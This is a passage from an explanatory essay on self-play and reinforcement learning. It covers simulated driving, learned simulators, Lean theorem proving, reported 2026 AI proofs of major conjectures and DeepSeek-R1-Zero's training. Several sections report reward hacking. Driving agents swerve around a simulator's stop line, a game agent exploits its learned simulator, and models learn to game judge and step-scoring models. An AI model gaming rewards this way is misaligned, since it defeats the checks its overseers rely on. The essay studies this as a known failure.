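Each of the earlier systems was trained or designed for one benchmark. Waymax has no overall score, so the GIGAFLOW team devised one. In nuPlan, the network had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and the team judged that none was its fault. Nine of the 15 came from sensor noise or from scenes that began in an impossible state.

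The paper describes the nuPlan and Waymax tests as driving among human drivers, which overstates their realism. The other cars start where real cars were, but a simple formula then controls their speed, and the pedestrians in nuPlan replay their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. Each scene lasts 15 seconds or less. The results show that the network copes with unfamiliar streets and imperfect data, but they are weaker evidence of how it would deal with people who react to it.

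A separate test measured how closely the network's driving resembles people's. The network scored 0.62, compared with 0.50 for vehicles that never move, 0.66 for the best imitation-trained system and 0.72 for recorded human behaviour. Much of human driving therefore seems to follow from wanting to arrive without crashing. The remaining differences could still cause accidents. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that drivers trained by self-play may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people, much as DORA did in Diplomacy.

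### From the simulator to the road

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained and tested the network only in simulation. In traffic made up of careful copies of itself, it drove an average of 3 million km between incidents, while American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. But the simulated cars always had their neighbours' positions. According to *Pictura* (2026), hardly any on-board sensors can supply the information that such drivers train on.

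Later projects try to replace that information with images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes self-play in which the cars receive simple camera-like images. *DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, first uses reinforcement learning to train a driver that is given exact positions, in scenes taken from about 920,000 traffic recordings. This driver scored 94.3 on nuPlan, compared with 93.8 for GIGAFLOW. The driver is then used to train a second network that receives only camera images.

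On the NAVSIM benchmark, the best version of the camera network scored 95.3, against 94.8 for the recorded human driver. It won by making better progress (92.5 against 87.5). The human scored higher on avoiding collisions (100 against 99.2), which probably matters more to most passengers. The system learned without human demonstrations, but its vision comes from models trained on huge collections of images, and recordings of real traffic supplied its starting scenes and goals. Xiaomi uses a version trained with self-play for real-world deployment, though the scores in the paper come from benchmarks.

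Researchers call the difference between a simulator and the real world the simulation gap. Training can make it worse, because a system that seeks reward will also find rewards that exist only in the simulator. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) describe an example in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, from their attempt to build a system like GIGAFLOW for the Estonian city of Tartu. Their simulator drew the stop line at a red light only across the lane entering the junction, and the trained cars sometimes swerved into the oncoming lane and drove around the end of the line.

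The networks also learned to give way at stop signs only when another vehicle was coming. Self-play can teach a car to give way because collisions reduce its reward, but the duty to stop at an empty junction comes from the law, and the team had deliberately left it out of the reward. The networks scored between 17 and 30 on three CARLA tests where GIGAFLOW had scored 92 to 99, although they had also trained on far less driving.

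The usual remedy is to randomise the simulator. If a simulated car always turns by exactly the requested angle, the network can come to depend on that, and a real car with slightly heavier steering will turn too wide. Sisask and colleagues therefore multiplied each car's steering and acceleration by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1, so the network had to adjust its commands to how the car responded. Without this variation, their cars made no meaningful progress when moved to CARLA, which simulates steering differently. Randomising helps only with the differences that are varied, and the Tartu team did not vary the length of the stop lines.

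Changing only a driving policy's interface can greatly reduce its success rate. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) took policies trained in CARLA and replaced both their observations and their controls to prepare them for a real vehicle. Success rates dropped to between 20% and 27%, even though these tests were still run in CARLA. The figures are rough because the tests covered only ten routes, but the same policy had the mildest collisions in tests on a real vehicle.

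Transfer can work much better when engineers can measure the gap between the simulator and reality. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues trained a racing drone in a simulator they had corrected with data from real flights, and the drone won most of its races against three human champions. However, the behavior of air and motors is easier to measure than the habits of other drivers, and a drone can crash on an empty course without hurting anyone.

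### Hours for chess, decades for cars

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, contrast AlphaZero, which mastered chess in hours, with self-driving cars, which took decades. They attribute the difference to safety. A chess program can lose a million games without harming anyone, but a company can let a car drive itself only where it is already fairly safe. The company collects experience there, improves the system and moves on to slightly harder conditions, so each round of learning has to wait for the one before. Prospect's summary of their view adds that unusual situations keep turning up on the road. Narayanan has since argued more generally, in a set of slides, that learning from the internet is over and AI now has to learn by doing.

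A hundred test cars, each driving 300 km a day, would need about 146 years to cover the distance GIGAFLOW simulated in under ten days. At the average American crash rate, they would need nine months to observe ten crashes, driving a distance the simulator covers in 70 minutes. Early in training, GIGAFLOW's cars drove out of their lanes and crashed, so no city would have allowed that part of the training on its roads.

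The history of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, mostly fits this argument. Google started the project in 2009. Its driverless service reached 14 cities 17 years later, in September 2026, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). Waymo still expands in stages. It began admitting people from the waiting list in San Diego in early September, and six weeks later it announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone there could hail a car.

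But the stages have become short. At the end of October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week across five areas, including San Diego, according to Lambert (2026), *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. Regulators' data compiled in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, show a record of about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California in September. The method took more than a decade to become safe enough for its first cities, but it now spreads to new ones in weeks. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, since a larger fleet gathers experience faster, but "decades" describes the time to the first reliable service better than the pace afterwards.

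Slow learning wasn't the only cause of the delay. Waymo also needed sensors, vehicles and permits, and the dates alone don't show how much of the delay came from these rather than from collecting experience. Better simulators might shorten the wait in other fields, and Tom Davidson, who studies the possibility of an intelligence explosion, replies that learning algorithms developed elsewhere could carry over to slow domains. The self-play drivers would be a good test of whether better simulators help, but they have no published safety record on public roads yet.

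### Worlds learned from video

A simulator can be learned instead of written by hand. A network is trained on recordings of a world to predict what follows each action, and an agent can then practice in it. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest adding something similar to self-play to generate the camera images that GIGAFLOW lacks.

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber tested an early learned simulator in 2018, using a video game in which the player dodges fireballs. They recorded 10,000 rounds of random play, trained a network to predict how the game would continue, and trained an agent entirely inside the network's predictions. In the most predictable version of the simulator, the agent scored about 2,100. In the real game it scored about 190, slightly worse than random play, because it had learned movements that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the simulator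 more random, the agent's score inside it fell to about 920, but its score in the real game rose to about 1,090. As in driving, the agent had learned the simulator's inaccuracies, and adding randomness reduced the problem.

Newer learned simulators are far more detailed. Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap's Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to simulate the game Minecraft from recordings of people playing it. An agent trained inside that simulation then found diamonds in the real game, which takes many thousands of actions, though it succeeded in only a small share of its attempts. The recordings supplied both the facts about Minecraft and demonstrations for the agent to start from. Such a system can practise indefinitely without playing the real game, but it cannot learn anything about the game that the recordings neither show nor imply.

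### Rules written as code

Language models can also produce simulators by turning a written description into a program. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues gave a language model the rules of a game in ordinary language and records of a few games played at random. The model wrote a Python simulator with functions that list the legal moves, compute the next state, assign the reward and detect the end of the game.

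The model's first version of the code often contains mistakes, so the researchers turned every move in the records into a test. If the simulator's prediction differed from the record, the model received the error message and revised the code. This continued until the code passed every test or the budget ran out. A tree search like AlphaZero's then used the simulator to choose moves. For games with hidden information, the model also wrote code that guesses the hidden cards or pieces from what a player has seen.

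The team tested the method on ten games, including four they had invented so that the model could not have read about them. The method matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model that chose its moves directly, in nine of the ten. If the code is correct, working through it also prevents illegal moves, which are common when language models play games.

The tests can only check situations that came up in the records. A few random games might never involve Go's ban on repeating a position, for example, so a program could get that rule wrong and still pass, and the search would then plan moves using the incorrect rule.

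This approach gets its facts from rules people have already written down and from records. It suits games, and perhaps tax codes or factory procedures, where the important rules exist in writing. For the heap with a red dot under one counter, a language model could read that picking up the marked counter loses and write a simulator with that rule. It would need records of real games to learn which counter is marked.

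## Mathematics with proof checkers

A self-taught driving system can exploit mistakes in its simulator, as the cars in Tartu did when they drove around the end of a stop line. A system learning to prove theorems can practise in an exact simulator, because the rules of logic are as definite as the rules of Go. But mathematics has no opponent and no fixed list of moves.

### How Lean checks a proof

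Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, statements and proofs, and it comes with a program that checks the proofs. Its users have built a shared library called Mathlib, which holds a large part of standard mathematics in this form. Someone proving a theorem gives Lean one instruction at a time, known as a tactic, and Lean replies with what remains to be shown. Here is a proof that two even numbers, a and b, have an even sum, with the instructions put into words:

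| Instruction | What remains to be shown |
|---|---|
| (start) | Some whole number r satisfies a + b = 2r |
| Write a as 2k and b as 2m | Some whole number r satisfies 2k + 2m = 2r |
| Use k + m for r | 2k + 2m = 2(k + m) |
| Multiply out | Nothing |

Lean then assembles the steps into a complete proof, and a small core program, the kernel, checks it against fixed logical rules, so a mistaken argument fails however convincing it sounds. For example, a prover that chose k for r would have to prove 2k + 2m = 2k, which is false unless m is zero, and no instruction could finish the proof.

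Proving a theorem in Lean is a lot like playing a board game. The position is what remains to be proved, a tactic is a move, and the prover wins when nothing remains. Lean computes each new position exactly, and a search can return to an old one any number of times. But the prover could have used any expression in place of k + m, so there are infinitely many possible moves. A failed attempt is also less informative than a lost game, because the statement may be false or the prover may be too weak. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every statement, whether a proof exists.

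Somebody also has to supply statements worth proving. In self-play, the opponent gets harder to beat as the program improves, but a theorem's difficulty is fixed. A program can generate endless true statements, such as 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 3, and Lean will certify their proofs, but proving them teaches the program very little. Lean also checks only what someone has written, which may differ from what they meant. If someone carelessly translates a problem into a claim about every number that is both even and odd, Lean will accept a proof of it because no such numbers exist.

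### AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's method to Lean. AlphaZero started from random parameters, but a random network would almost never write a tactic that Lean could parse, so AlphaProof started from human work. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) reports that the network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib.

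Next, AlphaProof needed problems to practice on. Many exist in ordinary language but few in Lean, so the team trained a language model to translate about a million of them. The model translated each problem in many ways, which produced about 80 million formal statements. Some translations were wrong, but a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement and can be good practice. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove the statements, so it could learn from false ones too.

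AlphaProof's network suggests tactics and estimates values, and a tree search looks ahead, as in AlphaZero. Because there are infinitely many possible tactics, the network can't give each one a probability, so it generates a sample for each position. The search uses this sample as its list of moves and extends the list at positions it visits often. Because the search keeps returning to tactics already on the list, it avoids the difficulty Jang raised about applying tree search to language models, which almost never write the same continuation twice.

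The reward also differs from AlphaZero's. Every tactic subtracts one point, so the value estimate predicts how many steps are left, and the search favours short proofs. When a tactic splits the goal into several parts, every part needs a proof, so the search scores the position by its hardest part. The network trains on successful proofs and can then prove harder statements.

For the most difficult problems, AlphaProof keeps training after it has seen the problem. A language model writes a huge number of variants, such as special cases, simpler versions and possible intermediate steps, and AlphaProof trains on these until it can prove the original. Training for a Generals.io program similarly began with an easier version of the game, in which the two bases were close together.

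Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six problems for high-school students. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants had solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. The students had two sessions of four and a half hours. According to Google DeepMind (2024), the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others.

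People contributed to AlphaProof in all four of the ways that they can contribute to a learning system:

| Human input | In AlphaProof |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | About 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics |
| Demonstrations | About 300,000 steps from human proofs |
| Tasks | About a million problems, and hand-made Lean translations of the Olympiad problems |
| Reward | Lean's rules, Mathlib's definitions and the cost per step |

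The million problems came without formal proofs, so AlphaProof had to find the proofs itself. Demonstrations were a small part of its training, and the problems were the largest human contribution after pretraining.

### Doing without the human problems

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a system that removes nearly all of this. Minimo is given only the axioms of a subject, the basic assumptions from which everything else follows. One network, starting from random parameters, both generates conjectures and guides the search for their proofs. A random network would normally write nonsense, so the team restricted its choices at each point to symbols that could still lead to a well-formed statement. Training pushes the network towards conjectures that it can prove, but only with difficulty. As it gets better at proving,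 these conjectures become harder, much as a self-play opponent improves.

Minimo learned to pose and prove harder problems in propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. It also got better at proving theorems from human sources that it had never trained on. This is the closest result in mathematics to AlphaGo Zero, but it covers only the elementary parts of those subjects. Nobody has shown that a system can get from there to the concepts modern mathematicians use, most of which people invented because they helped with a problem they cared about.

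Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover (STP, 2025) has a large head start because it begins with a pretrained language model. One copy of the model, the conjecturer, proposes statements that the other copy, the prover, can only just prove. STP proved 28.5% of a large collection of formal problems, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier method, which practised without new conjectures. But STP still depends on human problems. According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), the conjecturer works from existing "seed" statements, and even then its conjectures tend to narrow to a few topics. *Bourbaki* (2025) notes that the prover also keeps practising on the original training theorems.

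Existing theory gives little assurance that self-play will work here. As *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) points out, existing guarantees mostly concern players with opposed interests, while a conjecturer and a prover have different jobs and cooperate. No equivalent of the minimax theorem guarantees that they will produce good mathematics. A conjecture can be hard to prove just because it is long and tedious, and rewarding the conjecturer for difficulty does nothing to discourage such conjectures.

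Later systems attempted problems that nobody had solved. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes an agent from May 2026, whose developers included several members of the AlphaProof team. A language model proposed strategies and Lean checked the steps. The agent solved nine open problems, which again came from a person, the mathematician Paul Erdős.

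### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Since the 1930s, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time under these equations. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) answered it with a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In the solution, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches into a thin strand, speeding up without limit while its energy stays finite.

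OpenAI used an internal model that had been in training since 28 August. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, the company set large groups of agents to work on all the open ones. Each agent was a copy of the model that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message the others in its group. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, two of which require a proof that the fluid stays smooth and two a disproof, and OpenAI gave them to different groups.

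OpenAI also gave the agents some easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem for a fluid with no outside force in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. It used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents finished the proof 88 hours after the start. Writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours. Here Lean confirmed an existing proof, whereas AlphaProof had searched for its proofs inside Lean.

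The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, out of 300 billion for all the problems they attempted. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculates that all 300 billion tokens would have cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million.

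OpenAI's staff did roughly what the head of a research institute does. They chose the problems, noticed that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes the most promising one, moved the agents to it and encouraged them to try different approaches. They don't report supplying any of the mathematics.

### The dispute over credit

The rumours turned out to be about two mathematicians who were collaborating privately, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Scientific American traces their approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had realised that the outside force, an often overlooked part of the problem, might be enough to make the equations break down. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains that the method adds a small, fine-grained wave to an existing flow, which amplifies the wave until the wave dominates. The method then adds a finer wave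 to the result, and so on. After about a year of work with language models, Buckmaster and Alpöge used this approach on 15 August to prove that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. They published shortly before OpenAI's announcement.

Buckmaster found it suspicious that OpenAI had solved the version with an outside force, since hardly anyone else was working on it. The pair had also put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster says OpenAI did not answer when asked whether it had trained the model on those sessions, but he does not accuse anyone of taking the work.

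OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before publication, and that the two sets of proofs differ significantly. It says it cannot rule out the possibility, though unlikely, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

The public evidence doesn't settle whether the drafts influenced the model. The official statement of the problem includes the versions with an outside force, and OpenAI tried all four versions, so the agents could have found this route without a tip. But OpenAI itself says the rumours led it to start when it did, and it helps to know that a problem may be solvable before spending millions of dollars on it. If the drafts did influence the model, the proof is still correct, but it is weaker evidence of what AI can find from published mathematics alone.

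### Two proofs of VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s, and OpenAI released another later the same day. The conjecture compares two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a larger table, both multiply one entry from each row and column, in every possible way, but the permanent adds all the products and the determinant subtracts half of them.

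The minus signs make the determinant much easier to compute, because they allow shortcuts. A computer can find the determinant of a table with 100 rows in about a million operations. The best known methods for the permanent take roughly 2ⁿ operations for n rows, which is a 31-digit number for 100 rows. Valiant conjectured that no method using only addition and multiplication can reduce this to a fixed power of n.

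The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the two results. For some positive constant c, the number of operations must be at least

exp(c (log n)^(4/3)) in Anthropic's proof

exp(c (log n)^(5/4)) in OpenAI's proof

Any fixed power nᵏ equals exp(k log n). For every k, both c(log n)^(4/3) and c(log n)^(5/4) exceed k log n once n is large enough, even for a small constant c > 0, so either bound proves the conjecture. Both bounds are still far below 2ⁿ, and the true complexity of the permanent remains unknown.

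After a first look, Aaronson thinks the two proofs use similar techniques. Each compresses the problem in a highly nontrivial way and finishes with diagonalisation, a nineteenth-century method that constructs something different from every item on a list. Neither uses geometric complexity theory, an elaborate research programme that Ketan Mulmuley developed to attack a closely related question. That two companies reached similar arguments on the same day suggests known techniques were nearly enough, though experts had failed to combine them for more than forty years.

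### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on a single line. This means the number of primes up to any given size stays about as close as possible to its expected value. Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026, found with Anthropic's language model, Claude. According to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), the proof consisted of 17.4 million lines of Lean code and came without a readable version. Written out, it would have filled more than 250,000 pages.

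Nobody could have refereed the proof in the usual way, but the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib certified it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks. Experts had already confirmed that Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis was correct. Dozens of people compiled the code successfully, and two tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false one.

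The argument is based on one by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a counterpart of the hypothesis for systems built from polynomials. He used the fact that a polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repetitions. If it has a zero repeated ten times at each point in a set, the set can contain at most ten points. Constructing the right polynomial therefore limits the number of points. Stepanov's method uses derivatives to recognise repeated zeros, but whole numbers don't have derivatives.

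*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude got past this. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and guided the work to a suitable setting for the real one. There they tried chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, with each lift imitating a repetition. Claude suggested using a chain of √X lifts when counting primes up to X. Alpöge expects that suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians, says there were tens of others like it, and writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

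Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the model for months, and doubts that current AI could have produced the proof alone. Marcus may be right about this proof, but extensive guidance isn't always necessary. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Quanta Magazine contrasts Alpöge's months of work with the 377 results OpenAI had released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

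### New ideas or old ones

Most of what people have understood of these proofs so far extends human methods. The clearest case is a second Navier–Stokes result, this one without an outside force, which Buckmaster and Alpöge released on the same day as the Riemann proof. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that it follows one of the paths experts had expected. A computer first finds an approximate solution that repeats its shape at ever smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. The Riemann proof appears, from a very early look, to draw on the full power of the Langlands programme, a web of links between number theory and other fields that mathematicians have been building since the 1960s.

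One exception is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately, which was among OpenAI's October results. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, read it the night it came out. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes Moshkovitz as finding in it "a completely new bizarre code", unlike the two constructions that specialists would have expected. Moshkovitz also found the paper too badly written to read without AI help, so some of the strangeness may disappear once somebody explains it properly.

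Recombining known methods can still take a system beyond human knowledge. Stepanov's argument was available for decades, but nobody had turned it into a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Most human mathematics also puts old tools to new uses. AlphaGo Zero started with less human knowledge than these models. It had to rediscover corner sequences that Go players already knew, while the models learned from human-written text and the Navier–Stokes agents could also look things up.

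This supports the optimists about data exhaustion, although the models did need the existing stock of mathematical writing. There is no sign that a lack of new writing held them back, and they can add to the stock with proofs that Lean has checked. The timeline in Alpöge's letter begins with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends with the general form of the Riemann hypothesis on 16 November, so one company's AI result was a step towards another's.

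However, outsiders can't tell how the models became this good. Hubert and colleagues describe AlphaProof's training in enough detail for readers to list the human contributions. In its announcement, OpenAI says when its model's training began and that it was still going on, but not what text the model learned from, how the company rewarded it or how much it practised on problems with checkable answers. The passages Mowshowitz quotes from Alpöge's letter are about the collaboration, not how Anthropic trained Claude. The results therefore show what human text and further training can achieve together, but not how much each contributed.

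Some mathematicians and philosophers object to proofs that nobody understands. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something people can share and learn from. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) raised a related worry that an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes question could spoil it as a source of ideas. The question matters little for weather forecasts, since engineers already know how well their simulations work, and its value lies largely in the ideas people develop while trying to answer it. The Riemann proof has at least become shorter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic used Claude to cut it by 99.6% within a week, to 76,000 lines.

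Understanding also helps people decide what to ask next. Lean can't show which questions are worth asking, because it certifies any correct proof, even of a pointless theorem. People posed all the questions that these famous results answer, and mathematicians had spent more than a century establishing that Riemann's was a good one.

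## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and checked answers

The companies behind the 2026 proofs have said little about how they trained their models. DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, published its method for an earlier model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason by answering questions that a program marked. Its name echoes AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games or text. R1-Zero, however, started from a base model trained on human text, and people wrote most of its questions. DeepSeek left out only the stage in which a language model usually imitates worked solutions before reinforcement learning.

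DeepSeek first described the model in *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues published a revised account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in Nature that September.

### Marking answers in groups

For each question, the model writes 16 answers, each with its reasoning followed by a final answer. A checker compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against tests. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and following the required layout earns a separate reward. Neither reward measures the quality of the reasoning. The team avoided judge models for these questions because they had found that a model in large-scale training learns to game them.

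The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares answers to the same question. If answer i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct. Ignoring the layout reward, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433, so

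A₁ = (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73

A₂ = A₃ = A₄ = (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

Training makes the first answer more probable and the other three less so. If three of the four had been correct, each correct answer would have had an advantage of only 0.58, so a correct answer counts for more on a question the model usually gets wrong. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

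The full formula also limits how far one update can go. Write ρᵢ for the probability of answer i under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Training maximises the group's average of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The clip function keeps the ρᵢ inside it between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, making a good answer more than 20% more likely in one update does not increase the objective further. The last term penalises the policy π for moving away from π_ref, a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek kept this penalty small (β was 0.001) and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could still end up far from where it started.

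Like AlphaZero's value estimate, v, the group's average estimates the expected result. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to predict the reward from an unfinished answer. According to the supplement to the Nature paper, this network is usually about as large as the model itself, and the reward is hard to predict because later parts of a long answer may revise earlier ones. In DeepSeek's comparison, the older method came close to GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO's main advantage is that it is simpler and uses fewer computing resources.

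R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. That makes about 5.3 million answers, close to the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's first run.

### Higher scores and longer reasoning

DeepSeek tracked the model's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. In the January paper, the share of problems it solved on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Guo and colleagues report a final score of 77.9%. Both versions report 86.7% when the model answers each problem many times and only its most common answer counts. All three final scores are far above the average human entrant's.

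The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although length wasn't part of the reward. The model increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, and at one point in training it suddenly began to use "wait" much more often. Part of the growth depended on the team's length limit. When they doubled it to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both the scores and the length of the answers jumped.

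R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. The checker marked only the result, so the model wasn't rewarded for staying in one language. For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, the team added a reward for language consistency, which slightly lowered performance.

DeepSeek-R1 also trained on demonstrations, starting with a few thousand readable examples of reasoning, and on rewards from judge models. It scored 79.8% on AIME, barely more than R1-Zero, and did worse than R1-Zero on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%). But it scored 83.3% on a test of following instructions, up from R1-Zero's 46.6%. The added human guidance mostly helped with tasks that R1-Zero's training questions had not covered.

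### The human text inside the base model

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. That is roughly 12 trillion words, or about a twentieth of all the usable public text that Villalobos and colleagues estimate exists. The text included a great deal of mathematics and code. According to Guo and colleagues, this exposed the base model to many examples of reasoning, so it could already write plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

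Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have picked up its style of reasoning from another AI. To test this, the team applied similar training to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematical model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. With this training, Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally trained version. This shows that a model could improve without copying an earlier reasoning model.

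People also supplied the tasks. The training questions included 26,000 in mathematics, mostly from exams and contests; 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science; 17,000 programming problems; and 15,000 logic questions, some of them computer-generated. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to mark them without a system like Lean.

Pretraining helped R1-Zero as human replays helped AlphaStar, by making the first rewards easy to find, but even a pretrained model may be too weak to improve. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models started repeating themselves as their answers got longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. Qwen2-Math-7B improved too, so size is not the only factor, and that model's specialised training in mathematics probably helped.

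### Why tree search did not carry over

AlphaZero's search gives it a better training target for every move, and DeepSeek tried to get the same benefit for language. The team had the model divide its answers into steps and used a tree search, guided by a value network, to find good sequences of steps. They then trained both the model and the value network on the results and repeated the process. The search could improve answers when it used a value network trained beforehand, but unlike AlphaZero, the model did not keep improving from its own searches. The team adds that this failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

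Part of the trouble was the number of possible continuations. Three moves in Go allow at most about 47 million sequences, while three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow 10¹⁵, and an answer runs to thousands of tokens. DeepSeek limited how many branches the search could try at each point, but the search then tended to settle on mediocre lines of reasoning. Eric Jang expects AlphaZero's exploration formula to have a related weakness with language. Jang said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that it might favour obvious thoughts that are correct but don't help solve the problem.

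A search also requires evaluating unfinished work, and learning to predict whether a partial argument will lead to the right answer is much harder than learning to tell who is winning a game of Go. DeepSeek also tried using a second model to score individual steps, but steps were hard to define and check, and the model being trained learned to raise its scores without improving its reasoning.

Without search, the method treats a whole answer as if it were one move. Suppose a model follows a mistaken approach for the first 3,000 tokens of an 8,000-token answer, then recovers and gets the right result. GRPO makes the mistaken part more probable along with the rest. These errors average out over enough answers, much as they did in the counter game, but this takes a lot of computing.

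Dwarkesh Patel adds that marking an answer right or wrong gives a model very little information when it usually fails. If it succeeds half the time, each mark provides one bit, the information in a coin toss. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, each mark provides about 0.01 bits on average, while seeing the right answer would provide about 10.

AlphaProof combined a language model with tree search, but Lean reported exactly what remained to be proved after each step. Jang also thinks the structure of mathematics suits search better than that of a business negotiation. Patel suggests that language models may already do a kind of search in their written reasoning when they try an approach, abandon it and go back. R1-Zero's longer answers fit that description, though its training still scored each answer only once, at the end.

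### Does practice add ability?

R1-Zero's AIME score rose fivefold. The model may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally. If practice only improves consistency, pretraining text still limits what a model can achieve.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A made-up case with two problems shows how training can raise the score for one attempt and lower it for many:

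| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
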